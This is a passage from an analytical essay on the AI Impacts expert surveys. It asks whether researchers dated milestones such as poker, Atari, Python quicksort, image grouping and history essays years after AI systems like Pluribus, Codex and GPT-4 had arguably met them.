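The task was arguably feasible anyway. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019 before DeepMind moved on, and respondents were supposed to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to complete the task. Reading units from a picture is an ordinary vision problem that DeepMind could probably have solved in a year. It is much less certain that another year of work would have taken AlphaStar past the champions, who were still learning how to beat it. The median forecast in 2022 was 2025, a reasonable answer for someone who knew the published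 record.

### Angry Birds

Angry Birds is the opposite case. Players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks in as few shots as they can. The task is to "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players", and in 2022 the median respondent expected AI to do this by 2024, earlier than any other task on the list. According to the questionnaire, this is the goal of a contest for programs at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

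No program had beaten the best human players at Angry Birds when Alexander published his grades in June 2023. The 2016 respondents had been 90% sure that one would by then, and Alexander found no other milestone that was still unmet after their 90% date. The 2022 respondents again expected Angry Birds to be next.

Much of the difficulty of Angry Birds probably comes from the levels being new. Agent57 practised for years of game time on the same games its designers then scored it on, and the rules of poker don't change between hands. An Angry Birds program has to judge how a tower it has never seen will collapse. It gets only a few shots, and a small error in the angle can change everything that follows.

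The contest's record is weak evidence of what the best laboratories could have done, because most of its entrants are university teams. The commenter who told Levermore that the game was probably within reach may therefore have been right. Still, respondents expected AI to master this game, which was unsolved on the evidence available to them, three years before poker, which a program had already mastered. Across the list, Alexander found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

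### Verdicts

| Task | Best program before June 2022 | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Pluribus (2019) | Not shown: no tournament play | Met in 2019 |
| All Atari games | Agent57 (2020) | Not met: 57 games only, modest human baseline | Met in 2020 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | EfficientZero (2021) | Not met | Not met: needed two hours |
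| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | AlphaStar (2019) | Not met | Not met: no video input, champions still ahead |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | None | Not met | Not met |

On a lenient reading, AI had passed both the poker and Atari tasks, but the case for poker is stronger. The strict objection to poker is that nobody entered Pluribus in a tournament, and the survey's definition of feasibility largely removes that objection. For Atari, a strict reader can point to hundreds of games on which nobody has tried Agent57. It might fail at some of them, as it nearly did at Skiing. A respondent who knew all about Agent57 could therefore have put the Atari task a few years away in good faith, which is much harder to say of poker.

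If the lenient verdict on Atari is right, Atari belongs among the milestones already met, though neither grader includes it. The median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach it seven years after Agent57, which would be almost as large an error as the eight years for poker.

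## Had AI already written simple code and sorted unfamiliar images?

Besides poker, Alexander lists writing Python code for simple algorithms and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects as tasks that AI had managed in 2021, before the 2022 survey. Neither task involves beating a human, so there are no match results to check, and whether AI had managed them depends heavily on their exact wording.

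### What the Python task asks for

Most summaries shorten the Python task. Alexander labels it "Write Python code to implement algorithms like quicksort", and *The case for AGI by 2030* offers the forecast as an example of experts being too pessimistic about "simple Python". The full text, which Grace and colleagues print in an appendix, starts in much the same way: "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort." The system has to produce "code that sorts a list, rather than just being able to sort lists". Then comes a condition that the summaries leave out. The system "is given only" two things:

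- a specification that defines a sorted list
- a few sample lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort"

On a literal reading, nobody tells the system the algorithm's name or describes its steps in English, so it has to work out the method from the examples.

Quicksort picks one number, called the pivot, puts the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side until there is nothing left to split. Suppose the specification is that a list is sorted if no number in it is smaller than the one before. One of the examples might then show the list [3, 1, 4, 2] at each stage:

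| Stage | List |
|---|---|
| Start | [3, 1, 4, 2] |
| Split around 3 | [1, 2] 3 [4] |
| Split [1, 2] around 1 | 1 [2] 3 [4] |
| End | [1, 2, 3, 4] |

This would be an acceptable answer:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return xs
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x <= pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]
    return sort_list(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_list(larger)
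```

The code is concise and readable, but a strict grader could dispute that it is efficient. If the list is already in order, each split removes only one number, and with Python's default settings the program crashes on a few thousand numbers. A simpler answer would call Python's built-in sorting function, which takes one line and sorts any list quickly, but that answer wouldn't implement an algorithm.

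The system needs both the specification and the examples. *Learning functional programs with function invention and reuse* (2020) shows the problem with using examples alone. A system given only examples in which [3, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4] becomes [4, 5] may produce a program that reverses lists. The specification rules out that program, because reversing [1, 3, 2] gives [2, 3, 1], which isn't sorted. The specification alone isn't enough, since a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

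The word "undergoing" probably means that the examples show the intermediate stages. A list can be sorted in many ways (*Model-Driven Synthesis for Programming Tutors*, 2020), and an example showing only the start and the end would fit all of them.

### Earlier programs that learned from examples

Getting a computer to write a program from examples was already an established research problem, known as program synthesis. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) defines it as developing an algorithm that meets a specification or set of constraints, which nearly always include examples of correct input and output. The questionnaire's set-up closely fits this definition, so AI Impacts may have had such research in mind.

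These systems usually search through possible programs until one fits. *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (2017) describes a method that needs only examples from the user. The algorithm runs candidate programs in a simplified form that tracks only some property of the result, such as a list's length. It groups programs with the same simplified result so that it doesn't have to check each one. When it finds a program whose simplified result fits the examples, it runs that program in full. If the program fails, the algorithm makes its simplification more detailed and searches again, until it finds a program that works or proves that none exists in the language it is using.

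Supplying the examples could be a burden. MYTH, an earlier synthesiser that *Model-Driven Synthesis for Programming Tutors* discusses, needed an example for every smaller input as well. Someone who gave it an example of sorting [3, 1, 2] would also have to give it examples for [1, 2], [2] and the empty list.

Systems like these met the questionnaire's condition about inputs, but they typically wrote in small languages that their designers chose to keep the search manageable. They did not write the readable, general-purpose Python that the task requires.

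### Codex

The programs that Alexander's judges probably had in mind worked differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model. OpenAI built it by taking GPT models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, and training them further on 159 GB of Python from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A separate version of Codex powers GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in 2021.

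Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote themselves. For each problem, Codex receives the first line of a Python function and an English description, often with an example or two, and has to write the rest. A solution counts only if it passes every test for that problem. Problems have 7.7 tests on average.

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
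|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, an open model | about 11% | about 28% |
| Codex | 28.8% | about 70% |
| Codex-S, with extra training on correct functions | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not trained specially on code, solved none with one attempt.

To get the second column, the team generated *n* = 200 solutions to each problem and counted the number *c* that worked. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen solutions works is

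1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If only one of the 200 works, a random hundred will include it half the time, so the problem counts as half solved. This makes the second column a generous measure, and it assumes that something can tell the working solution from the others. When the team had Codex-S submit just the one solution that the model itself rated most probable, its score was 44.5%.

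Codex's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt was 90% for adding one to every number in a list, 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a particular way of scrambling text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex.

### Asking for quicksort in words

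If the task just means "write quicksort when asked", Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) tested it directly in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*. They asked Copilot for eight sorting algorithms from a standard textbook, describing each in English. They collected up to ten suggestions in each of three rounds, then repeated the whole exercise 30 days later. They counted a suggestion as correct only if it sorted lists properly and used the algorithm described. They first posted the study in June 2022, the month the survey opened.

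| Algorithm | Correct, first trial | Correct, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 17% | 17% |
| Bubble sort | 100% | 0% |
| Heap sort | 0% | 9% |
| Average of all eight | 45% | 17% |

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report higher averages, 51% and 35%, because they leave out the algorithms that Copilot never got right in that trial.

Copilot could write quicksort, but only one suggestion in six was right. One of the correct ones is almost the same as the example above. One of the incorrect ones puts alternate numbers into two lists, sorts each with Python's built-in function and joins them end to end, so it would turn [3, 1, 4, 2] into [3, 4, 1, 2].

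The questionnaire sets no minimum success rate, and a low rate matters less here than for most tasks because a program's output can be checked automatically against the specification of a sorted list. A system could therefore generate many programs and discard those that fail. If one in six is right and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct program. The attempts won't be fully independent, but Copilot found a correct quicksort in both trials.

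On this reading, AI had done the task by 2021 or, at the latest, by the time the survey opened. Researchers could have seen it do so in Copilot. But AI Impacts described a different task.

### Working from the examples alone

Neither study tested the literal set-up. HumanEval problems come with an English description, and Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also described each algorithm in words. The results show that these models could write Python, but not that they could discover quicksort from a few lists in the middle of being sorted.

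One person who says they took the survey raised this objection in an online discussion in 2025. They quoted the full question and suggested that "a simple program" in the usual summaries means something easier than what respondents had to forecast. They doubted that AI had clearly met the milestone even by then. As a test, they gave ChatGPT a description and some examples, apparently using the made-up word "foobar" in place of "sorted list", and it wrote a sorting program. The respondent marked the program wrong, partly because it had no separate line for a list with only one item, but another participant pointed out that it handles such a list correctly anyway.

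This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how many others read the question that way. It does show that a respondent could give a late forecast for a reason other than not knowing about Codex. But the test seems to count against the respondent's conclusion, since ChatGPT worked out what a "foobar" was.

A test from 2025 doesn't settle what was possible in 2022, but the survey asked whether a top laboratory could do the task within a year, and the necessary components already existed. In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system built to enter programming competitions and described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). AlphaCode writes a very large number of programs for each problem, runs them on the few examples in the problem statement and discards those that give wrong answers. It then groups the remaining programs by how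 they behave and picks at most ten to submit.

A laboratory could have applied the same procedure to the survey's task by putting the specification and the partly sorted lists into the prompt, generating a few hundred programs and keeping those that sorted correctly. Even if each program had only a 1% chance of being correct, 300 independent attempts would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one that worked. Chen and colleagues had already generated up to 1,000 programs per problem on a harder set of problems, so 300 would have been practical.

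The laboratory would also have needed a speed test, since slow methods such as bubble sort give correct answers too. If a model didn't recognise what the examples showed, its chance of writing quicksort might be far below one in a hundred. But failing to recognise them seems unlikely, because programming tutorials are full of worked examples of quicksort. OpenAI or DeepMind could very probably have done the task within a year, and might have needed only a few days.

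### Recall or reasoning

The main reason to doubt that writing quicksort proves much is that the internet is full of examples. Codex trained on code from 54 million GitHub projects, which must include thousands of copies of quicksort. Chen and colleagues wrote their own test problems because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Outsiders can't check for such overlap in the version that OpenAI offered to customers because they don't know what data it trained on, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022).

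Moradi Dakhel and colleagues reworded the textbook descriptions to make recall less likely. This helps only a little, because a model given a new description of quicksort can still produce code it has seen many times. Copilot's correct versions of quicksort had a structural similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. That could be a sign of recall, but there are also few natural ways to write such a short program.

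AlphaCode provides better evidence on whether these models could write code they hadn't seen. Li and colleagues trained it only on material older than its test problems. It solved 34% of those problems with up to ten submissions each. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, it finished on average in the top 54% of more than 5,000 entrants. Li and colleagues also checked its solutions for sections copied from the training code and concluded that it was not duplicating them. Most of these problems are much harder than writing quicksort. However, DeepMind had not opened AlphaCode to the public, as *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) notes, so most respondents could have known of it only through what DeepMind published.

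Codex did worse on problems that Chen and colleagues made by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can write a program with two such steps can usually write one with five. Codex could do more than copy, but it evidently relied a good deal on familiar patterns.

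Whether recall should count against a system depends on what "given only" covers. If it covers only the prompt, a model can qualify even if it has seen quicksort before, just as a human programmer has. If it covers everything the system has ever received, no model trained on GitHub qualifies. The neighbouring tasks favour the first interpretation because their restrictions on learning are explicit. For sorting long lists, the system must learn "without being given the form of the solution", and for the picture task, the training data must contain different classes. The Python task has no such restriction on training.

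Still, the task supplies a definition of sorting, which would be odd if the system could already know about sorting. Someone in 2016 would naturally have imagined a machine that learns the algorithm from the examples, and a respondent in 2022 could have read the task the same way. This is the strongest defence of the late forecasts for the Python task, which were 2025 by Alexander's medians and about 2027 in some other summaries.

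### Grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects

The picture task requires a system to "correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes". The system may train on "a similar labeled dataset", but its classes must be completely different. The new classes should resemble those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog.

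For example, a system might train on labelled photographs of trucks, teapots and terriers. It then has to group photographs of otters, violins and lighthouses by category, although its training included none of those categories.

Several lines of research come close to this. They differ in how much the system finds out about the new classes.

In few-shot learning, the system gets a few labelled pictures of each new class. Prototypical networks, a typical method from 2017, train a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same kind of object get similar lists. The method averages the lists for the labelled pictures of each new class and assigns every other picture to the class with the nearest average.

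The usual test uses five new classes with one labelled picture each, so random guessing would score 20%. On miniImageNet, a small benchmark made from ImageNet, the early methods of 2016 and 2017 scored around 45–50%. By 2021, leading methods that trained only on the benchmark's own pictures and classified each new picture separately scored around 65–70%. A method from spring 2022 reached about 95%, but its network had first been trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, which included objects from the benchmark's test classes.

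CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, can classify images using only the names of the classes, without example pictures. OpenAI trained its two networks, one for images and one for text, on 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. The networks learned to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of an otter", and picks the closest. It chose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about 76% of the time, without training on ImageNet's labels. This matched a well-known network from 2015 that had trained on more than a million of those labels.

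CLIP is a poor match for the survey's task. The system is supposed to sort images without being told what they show, whereas CLIP needs a list of names to choose from. Its training images also certainly included otters and violins. Graders who accept Codex even though its training data included quicksort can't excuse CLIP in the same way, because the image task explicitly requires new classes.

A less famous line of research, novel class discovery, fits the wording best. The system trains on labelled pictures of some classes, then has to sort unlabelled pictures of other classes into groups. One standard test uses 882 ImageNet classes for training and 30 others for grouping. Researchers match each group to the class it fits best, and the score is the share of pictures that end up in the right group. The best published scores rose from about 74% in 2018 to about 83% in 2020 and about 90% in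 2021.

This could be the basis for the judges' date of 2021, but Alexander doesn't say. There are several reasons to dispute the date:

- The questionnaire sets no pass mark. A grader who thinks that 83% is good enough would say 2020, and one who expects nearly every picture to be in the right place would say that AI had not yet done the task.
- In the usual version of the test, the system knows that there are 30 classes. It is harder to sort a pile without knowing how many kinds of object are in it.
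- The system usually also trains on the unlabelled pictures that it has to group. The questionnaire neither allows nor forbids this.
- Thirty classes is a small number. Errors become more likely as the number of classes grows, particularly if several of them are breeds of dog.

Alexander also marks a related task, recognising a new object from one labelled picture, as unmet. Few-shot benchmarks are closer to that task than to grouping. If the judges relied on few-shot results, they would need to explain why these count for one task and not the other. One possible reason is that only the recognition task sets a human standard.

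### Strict and lenient verdicts

The questionnaire's explicit conditions affect the lenient verdict on Python more than the one on pictures.

| Task | Best evidence before June 2022 | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python for simple algorithms | Codex and Copilot (2021), AlphaCode (2022) | Not met: the models had trained on public code | Not shown from examples alone, but very probably feasible |
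| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | Novel class discovery (2021) | Not met: few classes, and one picture in ten in the wrong group | Met in 2021 |

Neither the Python task nor the picture task is as clear a case as poker. In most summaries, the Python task looks like the more embarrassing mistake, since any Copilot user could get "simple Python code" by asking. Under the full wording, the question is about feasibility, and the right answer was very probably zero years, but respondents had to infer this from results on slightly different tasks. The picture task had a published result that fitted the wording, but only specialists would have known about it, and 90% accuracy on 30 classes leaves room for an honest forecast of a few more years.

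## Did surveys taken after ChatGPT repeat the error?

The 2022 respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. For its next survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts gave 2,778 researchers the same 32 tasks in the same words. By then, ChatGPT had been out for eleven months and GPT-4, a stronger model, for seven. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had also released chatbots, and most respondents had probably tried at least one chatbot.

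In Grace and colleagues' results, the date by which AI has a 50% chance of doing a task again falls after the survey for every task. That alone isn't a mistake. The fitted curves can't show a task as already done, so the 50% date would fall slightly in the future even if everyone answered "zero years". What matters is how far in the future it falls. Grace and colleagues plot the dates on a chart without printing the years, but the dates for all the tasks discussed below fall within ten years of the survey. The only widely quoted 2023 date is the one for writing Python code such as quicksort. *The case for AGI by 2030* gives it as 2025, down from 2027 the year before. So in October 2023, researchers still thought AI was more than a year away from writing quicksort.

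### How far the dates moved

Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing averages. The surveys asked for forecasts in years from the survey, so when someone wrote "2033", the team subtracted 2023 and recorded 10. The 1.24-year difference for the history essay is therefore a difference in years from the survey, though it is easy to misread as respondents moving the calendar date 1.24 years earlier.

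The figure therefore means that the expected wait became 1.24 years shorter, and about 14 months (1.17 years) had passed between the surveys. A researcher whose forecast for the essay stayed at the summer of 2025 would have answered three years in 2022 and a little under two in 2023.

The table subtracts the 14 months. The last column shows whether the aggregate forecast's calendar date moved earlier or later, judging by the order in which Grace and colleagues list the tasks on their chart.

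| Task | Wait became shorter by (years) | p-value | Date moved earlier by (years) | Aggregate date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no definite answer | 5.00 | 0.03 | 3.8 | Earlier |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2.52 | 0.08 | 1.4 | Earlier |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2.25 | 0.04 | 1.1 | Earlier |
| Explain moves in computer games | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.6 | Earlier |
| Easily googled factual questions | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.4 | Earlier |
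| High-school history essay | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Later |
| World Series of Poker | 1.04 | 0.37 | −0.1 | Later |
| Sort very long lists | 0.85 | 0.56 | −0.3 | Later |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 0.23 | 0.81 | −0.9 | Later |

The p-values test whether the wait became shorter, which it should have done just because time passed. The confidence interval would have to lie entirely above 1.17 years to show that a date moved. Of the 32 tasks, only writing a *New York Times* bestseller meets that condition (2.42 to 9.70 years). The interval for answering questions with no definite answer starts slightly too low, at 1.11. But the test could easily miss a real shift of a year or two, because it probably uses only the people who got the fixed-probabilities question, around 45 or 50 per task in 2022.

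In the aggregate forecasts, which use everybody's answers, dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and dates for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Python had one of the largest shifts. Poker, the history essay, picture grouping and list sorting were among the 11 that moved later. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 survey and found that 15 now had later dates. For folding laundry, a later date means only that progress was slower than people had hoped. For poker, it means that researchers in 2023 were further off than researchers in 2016, who had been roughly right.

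Part of the pattern arises because longer forecasts had more room to fall. In 2022, the median respondent thought that good answers to questions with no definite answer were ten years away, so ChatGPT could shorten that forecast by years. The essay forecast was only about three years, so it couldn't fall by five.

### Poker and Python in October 2023

Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, so AI had arguably reached this milestone before both surveys. The 2023 respondents still placed it in the future, at a slightly later date than the 2022 respondents had. If the aggregate date in 2022 was close to the median answer of 2027, the 2023 forecast was at least eight years too late.

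The case for Python was much stronger than a year earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems on HumanEval, where Codex had solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. That score may overstate GPT-4's ability a little, because the problems had been on GitHub since 2021 and it may have trained on them. But quicksort is far easier than most of HumanEval, and both GPT-4 and the free version of ChatGPT could write it on request.

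There was still no published test of the literal set-up, in which the system is given only a specification and some lists in the middle of being sorted, but by then any respondent could paste a few half-sorted lists into ChatGPT and look at the result. The only remaining objection was that the system must never have seen quicksort in training. Respondents who held that view should have moved the date much further into the future, since nobody was building language models without public code. A date of 2025 fits neither this strict reading nor the lenient one, and looks more like the answer of people who thought AI had nearly achieved the task.

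### The history essay

Under the questionnaire, the history essay must earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". Alexander and Levermore both accepted essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became available in February 2023. By their judgment, which rested on only a handful of essays, AI had met this milestone eight months before the survey.

There was better evidence by October. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gives the model's results on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 in US History, which put it in roughly the top tenth of candidates, and 4 out of 5 in World History. Two essays make up 40% of the marks in US History, and the rest comes from multiple-choice questions and short answers, so a candidate who did very well on those could probably get a 5 with mediocre essays. GPT-4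 got only 2 out of 5 on each of the two English exams, which depend more on essays. The history results are therefore encouraging but don't show that the essays earned high grades.

In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) had teachers mark essays directly. They took 90 topics from an online forum where students ask for feedback, and compared a student's essay on each topic with one from each of two versions of ChatGPT. On a seven-point scale, the teachers gave GPT-4's essays about one point more on average than the students' essays. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could write a high-school essay better than a typical student. But these were short argumentative essays on general topics, such as whether schools should teach children to compete or to cooperate. A history teacher would also check the facts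 and the use of evidence, which were chatbots' weakest points in 2023.

The condition about plagiarism has two possible meanings. When AI Impacts wrote it in 2016, a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for passages copied from other texts. ChatGPT composes new sentences, so it usually passes. Khalil and Er (2023), in *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two commercial detectors, which rated most of them highly original.

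By 2023, however, schools also had programs that try to recognise AI writing, including one that Turnitin, a leading plagiarism detector, had added in April. A respondent who counted these could say that an unedited ChatGPT essay might well fail. But such programs were unreliable. OpenAI's own caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

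So AI had probably met this milestone before the 2023 survey, and it was almost certainly feasible in the survey's sense. There was no obvious obstacle to a well-funded laboratory reaching it by starting from GPT-4 and working for a year only on high-school history essays. Still, a respondent who had read only about ChatGPT's invented facts could reasonably have forecast that the essay was a year or two away.

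### Three kinds of question

The graders credit ChatGPT with three tasks that involve answering questions. The standards are very different, and the short labels hide this.

For questions that have no definite answer, the system only has to "give good answers". AI Impacts gives the examples "What causes the demographic transition?" and "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" The task doesn't mention experts or set a pass mark. ChatGPT could list the main theories of why birth rates fall as countries grow richer and explain what is in dispute, and most readers would call that a good answer. This is the easiest of the three tasks to count as met, although the 2022 respondents forecast the latest date for it. The 2023 respondents shortened the forecast more for this task than for any other on the list except writing a bestseller, but still didn't treat it as achieved.

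The other two tasks require the system to beat "an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)" at answering "any" question that is easy to google. One covers factoid questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. The other covers open-ended factual questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on.

This standard is hard to meet on factoid questions. An expert with a search engine will get nearly all of them right, so a machine can hardly be more accurate, only quicker or equally good on every subject at once. Even the lizard question is complicated. Britain has three native species, but one, the slow worm, has no legs and looks like a snake, and wall lizards from the continent have also settled there. An expert would mention this, while a chatbot might confidently give a single number.

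The wording for factoid questions also requires the system to answer "having found the answers on the internet", a condition that the labels leave out. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when OpenAI released it. It answered from what it had absorbed in training, and it often made up answers that its training hadn't supplied. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Grading the factoid task as met by ChatGPT in 2022 means treating training on internet text as "finding" the answers there, which is a very loose reading of the phrase.

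By October 2023 some chatbots did search the web, but they were not reliable either. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four of them, including Bing, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Human judges checked whether the web pages each chatbot cited supported its answer. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. An unsupported sentence can still be true, so these figures are not error rates, but answers with such poor support would not seem to come from an expert.

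The evidence on open-ended questions is more favourable. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit, a discussion site, gave the same questions to ChatGPT, and asked health professionals to compare the answers without knowing who had written which. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer 79% of the time. But its answers were about four times as long, the doctors were volunteering in their spare time, and the professionals judged quality and empathy rather than checking each fact. Even so, ChatGPT did clearly better in a direct comparison with experts, on questions similar to the ones about microwaves and home insurance.

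| Task | Met by October 2023? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no definite answer | Yes | None serious |
| Open-ended factual questions | Probably | Little evidence outside medicine, accuracy not checked |
| Easily googled factual questions | Not shown | An expert with a search engine is hard to beat |

The 2023 respondents' forecasts were too late for the milestone in the first row of the table and probably for the one in the second. On factoid questions, a forecast of a few years was reasonable for anyone who read "any" and "better than an expert" strictly.

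### Learning to sort very long lists

Alexander's tables seem to credit ChatGPT with learning to sort, but this is the least convincing of the five verdicts. The milestone requires a system to learn an efficient way of sorting lists far longer than any it trained on. It is modelled on the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that trained on adding binary numbers of up to 20 digits and could then add numbers with 2,000. The system must also learn to sort "without being given the form of the solution". AI Impacts illustrates this condition with an earlier program that could sort longer lists, but only because it had trained on step-by-step records of a sorting algorithm at work.

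When ChatGPT sorts a list by writing out the result directly, it becomes less reliable as the list gets longer. In *Graph of Thoughts*, Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, lists of 32, 64 and 128 single-digit numbers. On the longer lists it regularly left out some numbers and repeated others. A list of 128 numbers is not long for this task, and the model had seen longer ones in training.

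ChatGPT can instead write a sorting program, which handles a list of any length. But a model trained on thousands of copies of quicksort has been explicitly given the form of the solution. AI Impacts also made writing such a program a separate task, so the sorting task would be redundant if the same ability counted for both.

Levermore relied instead on a specialised sorting algorithm, possibly LearnedSort, from 2020. It trains a small model on a sample of the list to estimate where each number belongs, puts the numbers in those places and then corrects the mistakes with an ordinary sorting method. It is fast, but it is a poor match for "without being given the form of the solution", because people designed the procedure and the machine learns only how the numbers are distributed.

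AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in June 2023, comes closer to meeting that condition. It built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, by trial and error. It was rewarded for correct and fast results and had no human examples to copy. Some of its routines were faster than those in the standard library of the programming language C++. But they sort only a handful of numbers. To sort a long list, the library still uses a method people devised to break the list into short pieces, then calls AlphaDev's routines on those.

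The program-synthesis systems described for the Python task offer another route to the milestone, since a program that sorts three numbers by a correct general method will also sort three million. But their designers usually supplied some of the building blocks, and the programs were often slow. A laboratory that combined these approaches might well have met the milestone within a year. No published system had clearly met it by October 2023, so the respondents who put it a few years away, slightly later than the 2022 respondents had, were not overlooking an obvious success.

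### Explaining a program's moves

The graders based their judgment of this task on only a few informal trials with ChatGPT, and the task as worded is easier in some ways and harder in others than those trials suggest.

It is easier because the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman", even if it isn't true. Suppose a chess program gives up a bishop because its search found a forced win nine moves later. ChatGPT might explain that the sacrifice opens lines towards the enemy king. That would satisfy a layman even if it had nothing to do with why the program chose the move. Language models in 2023 were very good at writing such plausible commentary.

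This case is harder because the task covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine" and requires an explanation of that machine's choices. ChatGPT explaining its own chess moves doesn't qualify, because it played chess badly. Someone would have to take games by strong programs, such as AlphaStar at StarCraft 2 or Agent57 at Atari, turn them into a form that a language model can read, and show the commentary to ordinary people. ChatGPT couldn't look at pictures until the month before the survey opened, so even putting most video games into a readable form was awkward.

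Researchers may also have had a stricter idea of explanation in mind. In the same 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 912 respondents whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, and only 20% thought this more likely than not. Anyone who took "explain the machine's choice of moves" to mean giving the true reasons would have had good grounds for forecasting a late date for the game task too. On the literal wording, a laboratory could probably have done the task within a year, but nobody had shown a system doing it. The evidence that the milestone had been reached is therefore weaker than the graders' "met" implies, and researchers who forecast a date several years out misjudged what was feasible rather than missed a published result.

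### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues and got 2,052 responses (10%). After removing people invited by mistake, the team analysed the remaining 1,580. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

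Neither Portfolio's report nor AI Impacts' short notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives a date for poker, Python or any other single task. Neither states whether the 32 tasks were on the questionnaire again, or what the team thinks about tasks that AI had already done. AI Impacts kept the whole list in 2022 and 2023, so it may well have done so in 2024, but these sources don't show whether researchers still placed poker in the future at the end of that year.

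The fourth survey's answers would be a sharper test than those of 2023, because the dates in several old forecasts were close. The median respondent in 2022 had expected AI to manage the Python code, the picture grouping and the history essay in 2025, a few weeks or months after the fourth survey. Portfolio reports that the team told readers the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its invitations. That would make forecasts of late dates less surprising.

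## Why would researchers date a milestone years after it was met?

In 2022, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of succeeding at poker gave a median answer of five, although Pluribus had beaten professionals three years earlier. They may not have heard of Pluribus. They may have assumed from the question that nobody had done the task, or read the task so strictly that Pluribus fell short. Or they may have given the number of years people tend to give for any hard but possible problem. Some published dates also depend on the form of the question and on how analysts average the answers. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they make different predictions.

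### They had not heard of the result

The surveys assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging might have had to forecast dates for tasks involving poker, laundry, Python and Atari. If respondents gave late dates because they didn't know the results, those who worked on games should have given earlier dates for poker than everyone else, and those who worked on program synthesis should have given more accurate dates for the Python task.

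Grace and colleagues publish no breakdown by research area, and the 2022 data could hardly support one. AI Impacts asked which area respondents had worked in longest, but probably only about a third of them saw the question, because it is in one of three blocks that share a position in the questionnaire ("4 of 7"). Roughly 92 people gave a date for the poker milestone in 2022, so about 30 of them would have seen the question, and perhaps two or three of those worked on games.

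The closest published comparison is by venue. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues compared authors from NeurIPS and ICML with authors from the four venues added to the survey. The two groups' dates differed by about 0.5 years for poker, 0.4 for Python and 0.1 for grouping pictures. The one large gap was 4.5 years, for the task covering all Atari games. The table doesn't show which group gave the later date, and one outlier among 32 tasks may be chance. Venue is also a poor stand-in for expertise, since most authors at any of these conferences work on neither poker nor code.

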